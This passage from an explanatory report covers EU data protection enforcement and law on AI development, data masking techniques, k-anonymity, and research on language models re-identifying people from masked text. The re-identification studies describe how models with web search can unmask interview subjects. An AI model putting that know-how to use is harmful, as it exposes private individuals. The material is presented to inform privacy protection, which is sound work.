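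The city argued that it was doing scientific research, as the German police did at first with their face recognition test. The Garante answered that research is not one of the city's institutional tasks and that the laws the city cited did not justify the processing. The lack of a legal basis was more serious because the data could reveal crimes and religious beliefs, which the law protects more strictly. The notices on the street and on the city's website were also incomplete and did not make clear that the microphones might record conversations. The city passed data to outsiders, including the police in Antwerp and Bulgaria's interior ministry, and did not carry out the impact assessment that Article 35 requires for high-risk projects.

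The researchers had tried to anonymise the material by blurring faces and number plates and removing user names and web addresses. According to Asokan, the Garante considered this inadequate because people remained recognisable by their clothes and build, and the researchers had not replaced the voices or changed what people said. The city knew about these weaknesses but had rated the risk of identification as low. The EDPB's later example of the dog walker in a black suit follows the same reasoning about clothing.

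The Garante prohibited further use of the data, ordered the city to delete it, and offered to halve the fine if the city paid within 30 days. It kept the fine low because it thought the city had acted in good faith. Trento said it would appeal and called the current law "totally insufficient" for such uses of AI, according to GRC World Forums. The mayor told a newspaper that cities can either develop such tools themselves or fall behind and depend on other people's, which may have been designed with less care. His point about who should build the tools is reasonable, but it does not explain why the city skipped the impact assessment.

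### Milan and other AI cases since

The closest later case is also Italian. AMAT, a company owned by the city of Milan, used AI to count pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles in footage from two mobile cameras. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali learned of the testing from a newspaper article and fined AMAT €9,000 in April 2025. Its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes the testing in unusual detail.

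After about a year of tests, AMAT began a phase it called pre-operation. The system recorded a few minutes of video, blurred faces and number plates within 15 to 20 minutes, and deleted the original. An employee then counted the traffic by hand in samples of about 15 minutes and compared the result with the AI's. If the AI was inaccurate, staff labelled frames from the blurred footage and trained it further. AMAT kept the blurred footage for a week, but it kept selected clips for the whole project because it had to run the old and new models on the same clips to tell whether the new one was better. In regular operation, the system processed each frame for a twentieth of a second and stored only counts.

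AMAT regarded the blurred footage as anonymous. The Garante disagreed, because body shape, clothing, the position of the camera or a news report about an incident could still identify somebody. It also held that analysing a frame for a twentieth of a second is processing of personal data, even if no human sees it. AMAT objected that covering people completely would have made it impossible to train the system, since the AI has to learn the outline of a body. The Garante called this irrelevant to whether the footage was personal data. Usefulness can still be an argument for processing personal data.

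The Garante did not hold that the training was unlawful. It had first accused AMAT of having no legal basis, but dropped this because AMAT is legally a private company and European regulators were still discussing how far legitimate interests can justify such projects. A public authority like Trento cannot rely on legitimate interests when it performs its official tasks. The remaining breaches concerned transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13), the impact assessment (Article 35) and the data protection officer (Article 38(6)). Street signs said that the system deleted images in real time, but it kept some clips for the length of the project. AMAT could not prove it had written the impact assessment before it started, and it had asked the data protection officer to write the assessment, although she was supposed to advise on it independently.

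The clips raise the same question as Digi, because a team may keep a test copy only as long as the tests last. An AI team that compares each new model with the old one on the same examples never quite finishes testing. It can justify keeping a fixed test set for as long as someone uses it, but the set should be as small as the comparison allows, and the team has to state publicly how long it keeps the set.

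Other AI fines have concerned products already on the market. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI over ChatGPT in November 2024 (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). The Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld OpenAI's appeal in March 2026, and the Garante has temporarily removed its decision from its website. In May 2025, the Garante also fined the company behind the chatbot Replika (EDPB, *Italy*).

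### How much the fines deter

The table compares the four fines and the one in Milan. The last column divides the fine by the number of people affected, where the number is known.

| Organisation | What alerted the regulator | People affected | Fine | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digi | Company's report after a hacker's warning | 322,000 | €208,000 | 65 cents |
| Norwegian Confederation of Sport | Its own report after a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre | 3.2 million | €125,000 | 4 cents |
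| Mobius Solutions | Deezer's report after data appeared on the dark web | 46.9 million | €1 million | 2 cents |
| Trento | Press reports | not known | €50,000 | – |
| AMAT | A newspaper article | not known | €9,000 | – |

Three of these cases came to light because the data was exposed, and two because journalists wrote about public projects that their organisers had no reason to hide. No regulator found the copy during a routine inspection. If a private company trains a churn model on a copy of its customer table, the regulator is unlikely to hear of it unless the copy leaks or an employee complains.

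A company that considered only money would compare the cost of avoiding real data with the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving one. Suppose the telecom company needs ten working days, at €400 a day, to prepare a masked copy. With a fine of €208,000 like Digi's, spending that €4,000 makes financial sense only if using an unmasked copy carries at least a 2% chance of a fine. Nobody knows the real chance, but the company can reduce it more cheaply by putting a password on the test server and deleting the copy on time. The fines therefore give it a stronger reason to secure and delete an unmasked copy than to avoid making one.

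The entry *MOBIUS SOLUTIONS LTD* in the Enforcement Tracker, a public register of GDPR penalties, ranks the Mobius fine 175th of 3,059. The fine was roughly 3% to 4% of the company's annual revenue of $30–40 million. The legal maximum for its breaches was €10 million. AMAT's fine was less than 0.1% of its turnover, and Trento's was about a quarter of the €210,000 it received for taking part in MARVEL, or an eighth if it paid early. The register files the Mobius case under general data processing principles, so its categories can't be used to count the fines that concerned test copies.

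Fines also come late and are often reduced. Mobius paid nothing for six and a half years after its employees copied the data, and Digi's final fine came five years after its test. The engineers who made the copies may well have changed jobs by then. Norway's regulator halved its fine before imposing it, and Hungary's cut its fine by a fifth. The Rome court's judgment on OpenAI will encourage other companies to appeal.

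Besides a fine, a leaked test copy can bring bad publicity, lost clients and the cost of informing customers. A deletion order could also hurt an AI team more than a moderate fine, because the team may lose the data it needs to improve or check its model. But someone has to make sure that the organisation obeys the order. The Comune di Trento's *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025) shows that two city councillors were still asking the mayor in November 2025 whether the city had deleted its recordings, almost 22 months after the Garante ordered it to.

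## EU rules that put synthetic data before personal data in AI development

The fines in Hungary, Norway, Italy and France rested on principles that cover any use of personal data, and the GDPR never mentions synthetic data. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, does mention it, and in two situations allows personal data in AI development only if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. The first is when a company uses sensitive data to look for bias, and the second is when it reuses old records in a regulatory sandbox, a test programme that a public authority supervises. Both exceptions are narrow, so for most prototypes the case for trying synthetic data first comes from the word "necessary" in the GDPR and how regulators interpret it.

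The AI Act also excludes most early work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. While the telecom company's analysts explore the customer table, they mainly have to comply with the GDPR. The pilot, in which staff phone customers the churn model picked, probably counts as real-world testing.

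### Sensitive data for finding bias

Checking whether a system treats an ethnic group worse than others requires knowing who belongs to that group. Ethnic origin is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, which organisations normally may not use. Article 10(5) of the AI Act was meant to solve this for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It allowed providers (the organisations that develop a system and release or use it under their own name) to use special-category data to detect and correct bias if they met six conditions.

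Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted it on entering into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms the date. The six conditions are now in a new Article 4a. Parliament and the member states had reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. It is separate from the GDPR amendments that the member states agreed on in October, although the Commission proposed both on the same day in November 2025.

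The main change is that Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators give the example of a risk-scoring tool for permit applications that keeps certain groups from getting a public service. Data protection regulators had worried about widening the exception. According to the National Law Review, they asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain "strictly necessary", and the final text uses those words for both the old and the new users.

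The telecom company's churn model is not on the high-risk list, so Article 10(5) would not have helped it, but Article 4a might. Suppose the company offers a discount to the customers the model ranks as most likely to leave. If the model ranks members of an ethnic minority too low, they miss the discount and pay more, and EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to goods and services. The exception in Article 4a covers bias that could lead to prohibited discrimination, harm fundamental rights or endanger health and safety. The company doesn't need the exception to check whether the model ranks older customers such as Ingrid Vos too low, because age is not a special category and her birth date is already in the table.

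| Condition in Article 4a | What the telecom company would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | Try public statistics first |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, up-to-date security, pseudonymisation | Store ethnic origin under codes, where neither the model nor the marketing team can use it |
| (c) Strict, documented access | Authorise two or three analysts and log what they open |
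| (d) No other party receives or accesses the data | Run the check on its own computers |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Delete the data when the corrected model passes the check |
| (f) Written reasons why the data was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Keep the results of the attempt under (a) |

Condition (d) is awkward for a company whose models run in somebody else's cloud, because the regulation doesn't define "other parties" and a hosting provider might be one. Under condition (e), if the telecom company retrains the churn model every month, it needs to check every version but has to delete the data after correcting the first one. Milan's traffic-counting company had the same problem.

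The exception covers only bias detection and correction, so the company can't rely on it to fine-tune the billing assistant on Tomás Ferreira's message about his hospital stay.

### Trying the alternative first

Condition (a) can be hard to meet in practice. The company has no record of its customers' ethnic origin, so it would have to ask them. Synthetic customer records could show whether the model reacts to a postcode, but not the ethnic makeup of the area. Census statistics can show that without identifying anyone.

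Suppose the model spots 60% of departing customers from the majority and only 40% of those from the minority. In some postcodes 40% of customers belong to the minority, and in others 5%. If nothing else differs between the areas, the share of departing customers that the model spots is

0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 60% = 52% in the first group of postcodes

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 60% = 59% in the second

The true gap of 20 percentage points appears as a gap of 7. The number of cases needed to distinguish a gap from chance is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the company needs about (20/7)² ≈ 8 times as many departing customers as it would if it knew everyone's origin. That is roughly 390 in each group of postcodes instead of 50, which the company may well have with 2,000 cancellations a month.

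The weak point is that the comparison assumes nothing else differs between the groups of postcodes. The first group may also be poorer or have worse reception, which could explain the 7 points. A company has a good argument for asking a sample of customers about their origin if it has compared areas with similar incomes and reception and still can't tell the cause, but not if it never looked at the census.

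### Old records in a regulatory sandbox

Article 59 lets a sandbox participant develop, train and test an AI system on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, under ten conditions. One condition is that the system serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, the safety and resilience of transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. The churn model does not meet it, because keeping customers is the company's own interest.

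A different model might qualify, such as one that predicts which landlines are about to fail, so that people like Ingrid Vos can always call an ambulance. The personal data must also be necessary to meet one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, because anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data can't do so effectively. So the company first has to check whether measurements for each street cabinet, which serves many homes, predict failures well enough. If they don't, it has to explain why it needs the fault reports of individual households.

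The other eight conditions concern what happens next:

- The company has to watch for high risks to the people in the data, and be able to stop.
- It keeps the data in a separate, protected environment under its own control, where only authorised people have access.
- It may share the original data only as data protection law allows, and may not take personal data created in the sandbox out of it.
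- The work must not lead to decisions affecting the people in the data or limit their data protection rights.
- The company deletes the data when it leaves the sandbox or when the retention period ends.
- It keeps logs of the processing while it takes part.
- It documents how and why it trained and tested the system, with the results.
- The authority's website carries a short summary of the project.

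The ban on decisions means the company can't send a technician to Ingrid Vos's house based on the prototype's prediction of a fault there. It can compare predictions with faults that have already happened, but a pilot needs another legal basis. Police forces can use Article 59 only if a specific EU or national law allows it, and the same conditions apply.

### Legitimate interest and the search for less intrusive means

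Most teams use neither exception and have to justify using personal data under the GDPR alone. In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion isn't binding law, but national regulators work from it when a company relies on legitimate interests. It breaks the assessment into three steps.

The company identifies its interest, which must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. The board gives a conversational assistant for users as an example, so the billing assistant should meet these conditions.

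The next test is necessity, the search for less intrusive means that the CNIL also requires. The board considers the processing unnecessary if the company could reach its goal with a model that doesn't involve personal data. The amount of data also matters, so a company that needs some real records still has to justify how many. The alternative may also be a method that needs no synthetic data. If most people who cancel do so in the month after losing a discount, the telecom company could phone everyone whose discount has just ended, without training a model.

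In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the effects on the people concerned and considers whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. Safeguards can change the outcome. The board mentions replacing names and e-mail addresses in training text with fake ones, leaving some time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. These safeguards can't make up for failing the necessity step. If tariffs and invented messages are enough to build the assistant, Tomás Ferreira's message isn't necessary, even if he can opt out.

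### When a trained model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the board also concluded that a finished AI model can contain personal data, although some companies had argued that it contains only numbers. For a model to count as anonymous under the usual standard, the chance must be insignificant both that somebody extracts training data about a person from the model itself and that somebody obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

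How much the telecom company's churn model reveals about customers depends on how the company builds it. A formula that multiplies each of 20 columns by a weight, fitted to 200,000 customers, reveals very little about any of them. A method that compares each new customer with the most similar past ones has to store the past customers' records in the model. A language model fine-tuned on support messages falls in between, because it might complete "My number is" with Tomás Ferreira's phone number.

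Regulators decide case by case. The board suggests they look at how the company chose and reduced its training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the documentation doesn't show that the measures worked, a regulator may conclude that the company has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators can even order it to delete the model.

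The same test applies to a generator fitted to the customer table, and the company needs a legal basis for fitting it.

### Article 88c: proposed, rejected and revived

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* summarises the article as allowing organisations to rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. The draft required data minimisation when choosing sources, training and testing; protection against the disclosure of data that remains in a model; more transparency; and an unconditional right to object, but it did not mention synthetic data.

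The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 10 February. Accounts of their view of Article 88c differ. MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion* lists it among the proposals whose aims the two bodies supported but which they wanted to improve, and Agence Europe (2026) reported that they were in favour if there were safeguards. The opinion itself, as quoted in PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, is less supportive, stating that a specific provision "does not appear necessary" because Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed that legitimate interests can cover AI models.

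The confusion probably has two sources. The regulators' summary, the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, puts this objection under the heading "Changes that need fine-tuning", which sounds like qualified support. Stevens & Bolton notes that the regulators also conditionally welcomed a separate proposal, an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training incidentally. They accepted the principle behind Article 88c but thought the article itself unnecessary.

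The member states at first went further and rejected the article outright in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the rejection as final. But Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and a leaked Irish draft, which noyb's *KI* (2026) attacked, revived the idea. On 21 October the member states approved it as Article 88 bis.

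The package passed, although Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). noyb nevertheless names Germany as a supporter of the AI clause. Both accounts can be right, because the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new article as allowing companies to process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. According to noyb, the Council's safeguards only repeat existing duties. For instance, the right to object is the ordinary one in Article 21, under which a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right.

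noyb's objection that the text would presume a legitimate interest looks overstated as far as necessity is concerned, because Article 6(1)(f) covers only processing that is necessary for the interest, and the data minimisation rule in Article 5 applies whatever the legal basis. But the article could make necessity easier to show. If the telecom company's purpose is to lose fewer customers, it has to consider phoning people whose discounts have ended. If its purpose is to develop an AI model, that alternative drops out, and only synthetic or anonymous training data remains to be ruled out. Much will depend on which description regulators accept.

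None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions come after that.

### What the Irish regulator has seen

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies approach the DPC's supervision team voluntarily, ideally before they process any data, so that it can influence a product's design. In those years the team dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, and most of these exchanges ended with recommendations.

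The review has a chapter on data minimisation, which the DPC lists among the areas where it obtained significant improvements, along with legal basis, transparency and the protection of children. The DPC was judging its own work, and its announcement gives no figure for how much less data companies used. Meta and LinkedIn had to introduce data minimisation measures before training generative AI on European users' data, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, but the DPC did not declare either company's processing compliant.

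On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks talking to global technology companies about AI agents and related model training. The telecom company from the example would be unlikely to get this kind of attention. It would do the assessment alone and keep it on file.

### Who has to prove that synthetic data will not do

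The burden of proof is on the organisation that wants to use real records. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles, including data minimisation. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that the controller must prove its processing is lawful. A customer who complains doesn't have to show that synthetic data would have worked. Article 4a also requires written reasons under condition (f), and Article 59 requires documentation of training and testing.

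What counts as proof is much less clear, because none of these provisions specifies how much worse the alternative has to be. Suppose a company's staff phone 500 customers a week. A model trained on real records picks 500 customers, of whom 60 were about to leave, and a model trained on synthetic records picks 500, of whom 54 were. If the two lists are independent, a difference of six in one week could easily be due to chance, and the company would need about twelve weeks of lists to be reasonably sure that the difference is real. Even then, somebody has to decide whether reaching six more of these customers a week justifies training on the records of 200,000 people.

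The comparison also requires the real records that the company is trying to justify using. The company could limit the privacy risk by running the test once, on a tenth of its customers, in a closed system, and deleting the copy on a fixed date. It could also decide in advance what result would make it choose the synthetic version, so it can't move the threshold after seeing the figures. Published results for similar tasks may make the test unnecessary, though a regulator could reasonably ask whether the customers in those studies resemble the company's own.

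A weak justification for using personal data is most likely to be challenged in a sandbox, where an authority agrees a plan with the company and follows the work. Elsewhere, the company decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough, and a regulator usually reads them only after a leak, a press report or a complaint. The Norwegian sports confederation had not assessed the risks adequately before its test, so it had little to defend itself with at that point.

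## Masking customer data: how it works and where it fails

Teams that rule out raw production data usually try masking next, and nearly all the managers Perforce surveyed said their companies mask data. Masking a column of names is easy. The other columns are harder because together they can still identify a person. Free text is also harder because a program has to find the names before it can replace them.

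### Six techniques on the customer table

Suppose the telecom company wants to give its churn team a masked copy of the customer table. For each column, its engineers can choose among six common techniques:

| Technique | Original value | Masked value | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Ingrid Vos | (blank) | Nobody |
| Substitution | Ingrid Vos | Anna Berg | Nobody, unless someone keeps a list |
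| Tokenisation | 163950 | K7Q2 | Whoever has the list of codes |
| Format-preserving encryption | 163950 | 482017 | Whoever has the key |
| Shuffling | €49.90, €18.00, €61.50 | €18.00, €61.50, €49.90 | Nobody, unless someone keeps the old order |
| Coarsening | 29 Jul 1938, 9163 | 1930s, 91xx | Nobody |

Redaction deletes the value. Removing Ingrid Vos's name doesn't affect the churn model, which doesn't use names, but a program that prints invoices may fail if the name field is empty.

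Substitution replaces each real value with an invented one. The list of replacement names should include accented ones, or tests on the masked copy will miss bugs that names like "Tomás" trigger.

Tokenisation replaces the value with a random code and stores the pair in a separate list called a vault. Whenever 163950 appears again, the masking program looks it up and writes K7Q2. The vault needs as much protection as the original table. Some teams avoid having one by computing the code with a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output and cannot be run backwards. This offers little protection for customer numbers, because there are only a million six-digit numbers, and anyone with a laptop can hash all of them and see which one produces a given code. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this.

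Format-preserving encryption scrambles a value with a secret key so that a six-digit number becomes another six-digit number. This suits older programs that would reject a value containing letters. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit computed from the others, so the masking program has to recalculate it after scrambling. Otherwise, only about one in ten scrambled numbers will have the right check digit.

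Shuffling keeps all the values in a column but moves them to different rows. The three bills still add up to €129.40, but Tomás Ferreira now pays €61.50 for a 20 GB mobile plan. No tariff allows that, so the copy is useless for testing the billing assistant. Coarsening makes a value less exact. For dates and places, it is often the only technique that leaves the model anything to learn from.

### Masked copies, masked views and consistent codes

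With static masking, a thief who breaks into the test server gets only the masked copy. Dynamic masking leaves the database as it is and changes what each user sees, so a support agent might see only the last three digits of a phone number while the billing department sees the whole number.

Dynamic masking suits a pilot, which needs today's invoices, but it protects data less than a static masked copy does. The real values are still in the database, and an administrator or a program with a more powerful login gets them unmasked. An analyst may also be able to search by a masked column. If a search for customers born on 29 July 1938 in postcode 9163 returns one row, the analyst knows whose row it is. A static copy is safer for building and testing.

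Either way, the masking program has to give a customer the same code in every table, so that the invoices still match the customer. Small errors in the data can prevent this. For example, if some old invoices have a space before the customer number, the program treats it as a different value and assigns a different code. An engineer could spot and remove the space in the original table, but the masked table no longer shows it. The company should clean up its customer numbers before masking them.

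Consistent codes also weaken privacy, because they link years of invoices and messages into one person's history. The company can limit this by using new codes for each project, so that nobody can use them to join the churn team's copy to the assistant team's.

### What the remaining columns give away

After tokenisation and coarsening, the three rows might look like this:

| Code | Born | Area | Plan | Months as customer | Support calls, last 90 days | Cancelled |
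|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M8 | 1960s | 40xx | Fibre 500 | 87 | 3 | yes |
| T5X1 | 1990s | 11xx | Mobile 20 GB | 5 | 4 | no |
| K7Q2 | 1930s | 91xx | Landline + TV | 312 | 2 | no |

A neighbour who remembers when Marta Lindqvist had her fibre connection installed could probably find her row and learn that she has cancelled. Ingrid Vos's 26 years with the company may be enough to find her row too.

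The usual way to measure this risk is k-anonymity. A team lists the columns that an outsider might know about someone, such as birth date and postcode. The table is k-anonymous if every combination of values that appears in those columns appears in at least k rows. With k = 5, an outsider who knows all those facts about Ingrid Vos can narrow the search to five rows at best. The UK's standard for health data uses k = 5, according to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

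Suppose the company's 200,000 customers live in 2,000 postcodes spread over 100 two-digit areas, that their birth dates span 80 years, and that there are ten plans. Dividing the customers by the number of possible combinations gives the average group size:

| What the outsider knows | Possible combinations | Customers per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date, postcode | 58.4 million | 0.003 |
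| Birth year, postcode | 160,000 | 1.25 |
| Birth year, two-digit area | 8,000 | 25 |
| Birth decade, two-digit area | 800 | 250 |
| Birth decade, two-digit area, plan | 8,000 | 25 |
| The same, plus months as customer (300 values) | 2.4 million | 0.08 |

In the first line, almost everyone is the only person in their group. Krčo and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that postal code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Coarsening the data makes the groups comfortably large, but one precise column makes them small again.

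These are averages, but k-anonymity depends on the smallest group. Few customers were born in the 1930s, so Ingrid Vos's group is much smaller than Tomás Ferreira's. The company can merge her decade with the next one or delete her row. The churn model then learns less about the oldest customers, or nothing if their rows are deleted.

Even a table that passes can reveal information about a person. If all five people in a group cancelled, an outsider who knows that Marta Lindqvist is in the group can tell that she cancelled without finding out which row is hers. Such a table would fail the EDPB's test against inference.

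### Finding names in free text

The billing assistant can't do without text, because customers write to it in sentences. A good masking tool might leave this of Tomás Ferreira's message:

> Hello, (name) here, customer (number). My October bill is €36 instead of €18. I was in hospital until the 12th so I only saw it today. My sister (name) paid it from her account, please refund her and not me. My number is (phone).

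Anyone who also has the coded billing table can look for a customer who normally pays €18, was charged €36 in October, and had the invoice paid by somebody else. Probably only one row fits, and that row can now be linked to a hospital stay.

That is the result if the tool finds everything. Masking tools for text look for patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row, and use a trained model to recognise names from their context. Researchers measure them by recall, the share of identifying items a tool finds. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) lists ten recent systems for medical notes with recalls between 86% and 99.6%, and describes about 95% as the practical benchmark. Tomás Ferreira's message contains four identifying items. At 95% recall, if misses are independent, the chance that a tool catches all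 four is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Of 5,000 such messages, about 930 would still contain an identifying name or number.

General-purpose tools often do worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four of them on 1,773 hand-checked pages from a widely used collection of 400,000 documents. Presidio, Microsoft's free tool, found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's service found 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's paid Azure service 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information in the collection. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports that two rival tools, set to a false alarm rate of 0.25%, found only 71% and 82% of card numbers, even though their fixed format should make them easy to detect. The paper's own detector found 99%, in a test run by its developers.

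Health details and other sensitive facts are harder to detect because they have no fixed format. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial texts in 25 languages. In the most sensitive category, which includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Presidio found 7% of the items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith", compared with 84% for Claude. The annotators often disagreed about which items were the most sensitive, so the percentages are approximate, but that disagreement can't explain a 70-point gap.

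Language models are therefore currently better at masking, and newer models than these two probably do even better. But a company that sends its messages to a hosted model for masking gives another company the unmasked text. It can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers.

### Language models that identify people from masked text

Until recently, working out who wrote a text that contained no names took a patient investigator. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with codes in place of their names, and journalists identified one of them from her searches. Language models can now do this kind of work quickly, and researchers have measured how often they can still identify people after masking.

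Krčo and colleagues drew 100 profiles with unusual combinations of characteristics from US census data and gave each an invented name, address and phone number. A language model then wrote a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting around each profile. Krčo and colleagues masked the texts with 12 different tools and asked GPT-4.1 to guess the person's details. They counted someone as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier such as a phone number, or enough other facts that fewer than five Americans would match. Before masking, this happened for nearly every text. After masking, it still happened on average for 44% of texts that stated the details in the usual form and 69% of texts that used slang or odd formatting.

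Azure's service did best, with 22% and 33%, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. The same service missed 30% of the Social Security documents, so a company can't rely on somebody else's ranking and should test a tool on a few hundred of its own messages, in its customers' language. On a smaller set of texts, Presidio's rate was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish.

Other experiments gave the models a search engine. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had held with 1,250 people about their work and published without names. In 53 of them, about 4%, a search agent found verifiable evidence of the speaker's identity or a very short list of candidates. After the researchers masked those 53 transcripts with Presidio, three models with web access still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the speakers. The clues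 were in the descriptions of people's work, which contain few names to mask.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on 822 people whose identities were certain because they had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a fictional interview with each person based on their websites, and reviewers removed the direct identifiers. The best of the 15 model set-ups identified 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15% to 28% even without web search, apparently from what they had learned in training. Cutting off internet access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it for people with a public profile.

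Wen and Li then tried defences on 143 transcripts that at least one set-up had cracked, with 12 set-ups as attackers:

| Treatment of the transcripts | Share of the text changed | Average success of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing direct identifiers | – | 75% |
| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62% |
| Masking with Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 46% |
| Deleting passages that a specially trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35% |
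| Replacing personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

False details worked best for the amount of text they changed, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Instructing the models to respect the speakers' privacy cut the average to 22%, but one model that never gave a name had still identified the person in 62% of the transcripts. A company can't rely on such an instruction, since an attacker would leave it out.

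None of these percentages measures the risk for an average customer. The people in *AgentDoxx* had all put information about themselves online, and Ingrid Vos probably hasn't. D'Entremont and colleagues tested the kind of search data that an EU law obliges Google to share with competitors. They tried to identify users in a sample prepared under the European Commission's rules, which among other things break each user's history into runs of at most three searches. With the help of an AI model, they looked for the searches of 98,501 people who had, for instance, attended a conference or a sports event. Google confirmed matches for 0.094% of them, or about 93 people, and each match took three hours and cost €105. The researchers had set 0.47% as the limit for an insignificant risk. They assumed that Google's detectors catch enough of the names people type, and did not try to identify anyone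 from the names the detectors miss.

Much of the difference comes from how much each person said. Three short searches contain far less information about someone than a long interview. A single support message is closer to the searches, but ten years of a customer's messages linked by one consistent code are closer to the interview.

d'Entremont and colleagues also separate the two things a company can influence:

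risk = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Masking makes an attempt to re-identify customers less likely to succeed, while access limits, logs and a ban on combining the data with other sources make people less likely to try. If one in ten people who could open the masked messages would try, and 30% of attempts would succeed, the risk is 3%. In a locked environment where only one in a hundred would try, the risk falls to 0.3% with no further masking.

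### What masking costs a model

Shuffling is the clearest example of how a masked table can look intact but be useless for training. Suppose a fifth of the telecom customers phoned support three times or more, and 3% of them cancel each month, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is then 1%. After an engineer shuffles the column of support calls, 1% of both groups cancel, and the churn model can no longer learn that frequent callers are more likely to leave. The column's average and spread haven't changed, so a routine check of the masked copy would find nothing wrong.

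Coarsening does milder damage, and how much depends on where the team sets the group boundaries. If contracts run for 24 months, many customers will leave in month 24. A table that gives only full years groups that month with the eleven after it, which hides the peak. Before masking, someone who knows the business should identify which boundaries matter.

Masking text can remove context that an assistant needs. A tool that masks dates along with names removes "October" from Tomás Ferreira's message, so the assistant can no longer identify which invoice to open. Li and colleagues measured this kind of loss in interviews. They paired facts about each speaker's background with facts about what the speaker had said, then had a language model check how many of the 4,758 pairs it could still recover after masking. Presidio kept 95.6% of the pairs. The researchers' own method, which rewrites the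 identifying passages, kept 72% to 76% and cut the number of identified speakers from between 26 and 40 to between 0 and 7. A method that replaces words at random under differential privacy protected every speaker at its strictest setting but kept none of the pairs.

The comparison counts surviving facts, and a trained model's accuracy could fall by more or less than the share of facts lost. An assistant learning to phrase an apology for a double bill doesn't need to know anyone's profession, but losing a quarter of the facts would seriously harm the work of a researcher studying the interviews. For the churn model, the company can measure the loss in accuracy with the same kind of closed, one-off comparison it would run for synthetic records.

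### When coded data is personal data

Coded data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case behind this principle began with the collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary view about compensation. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

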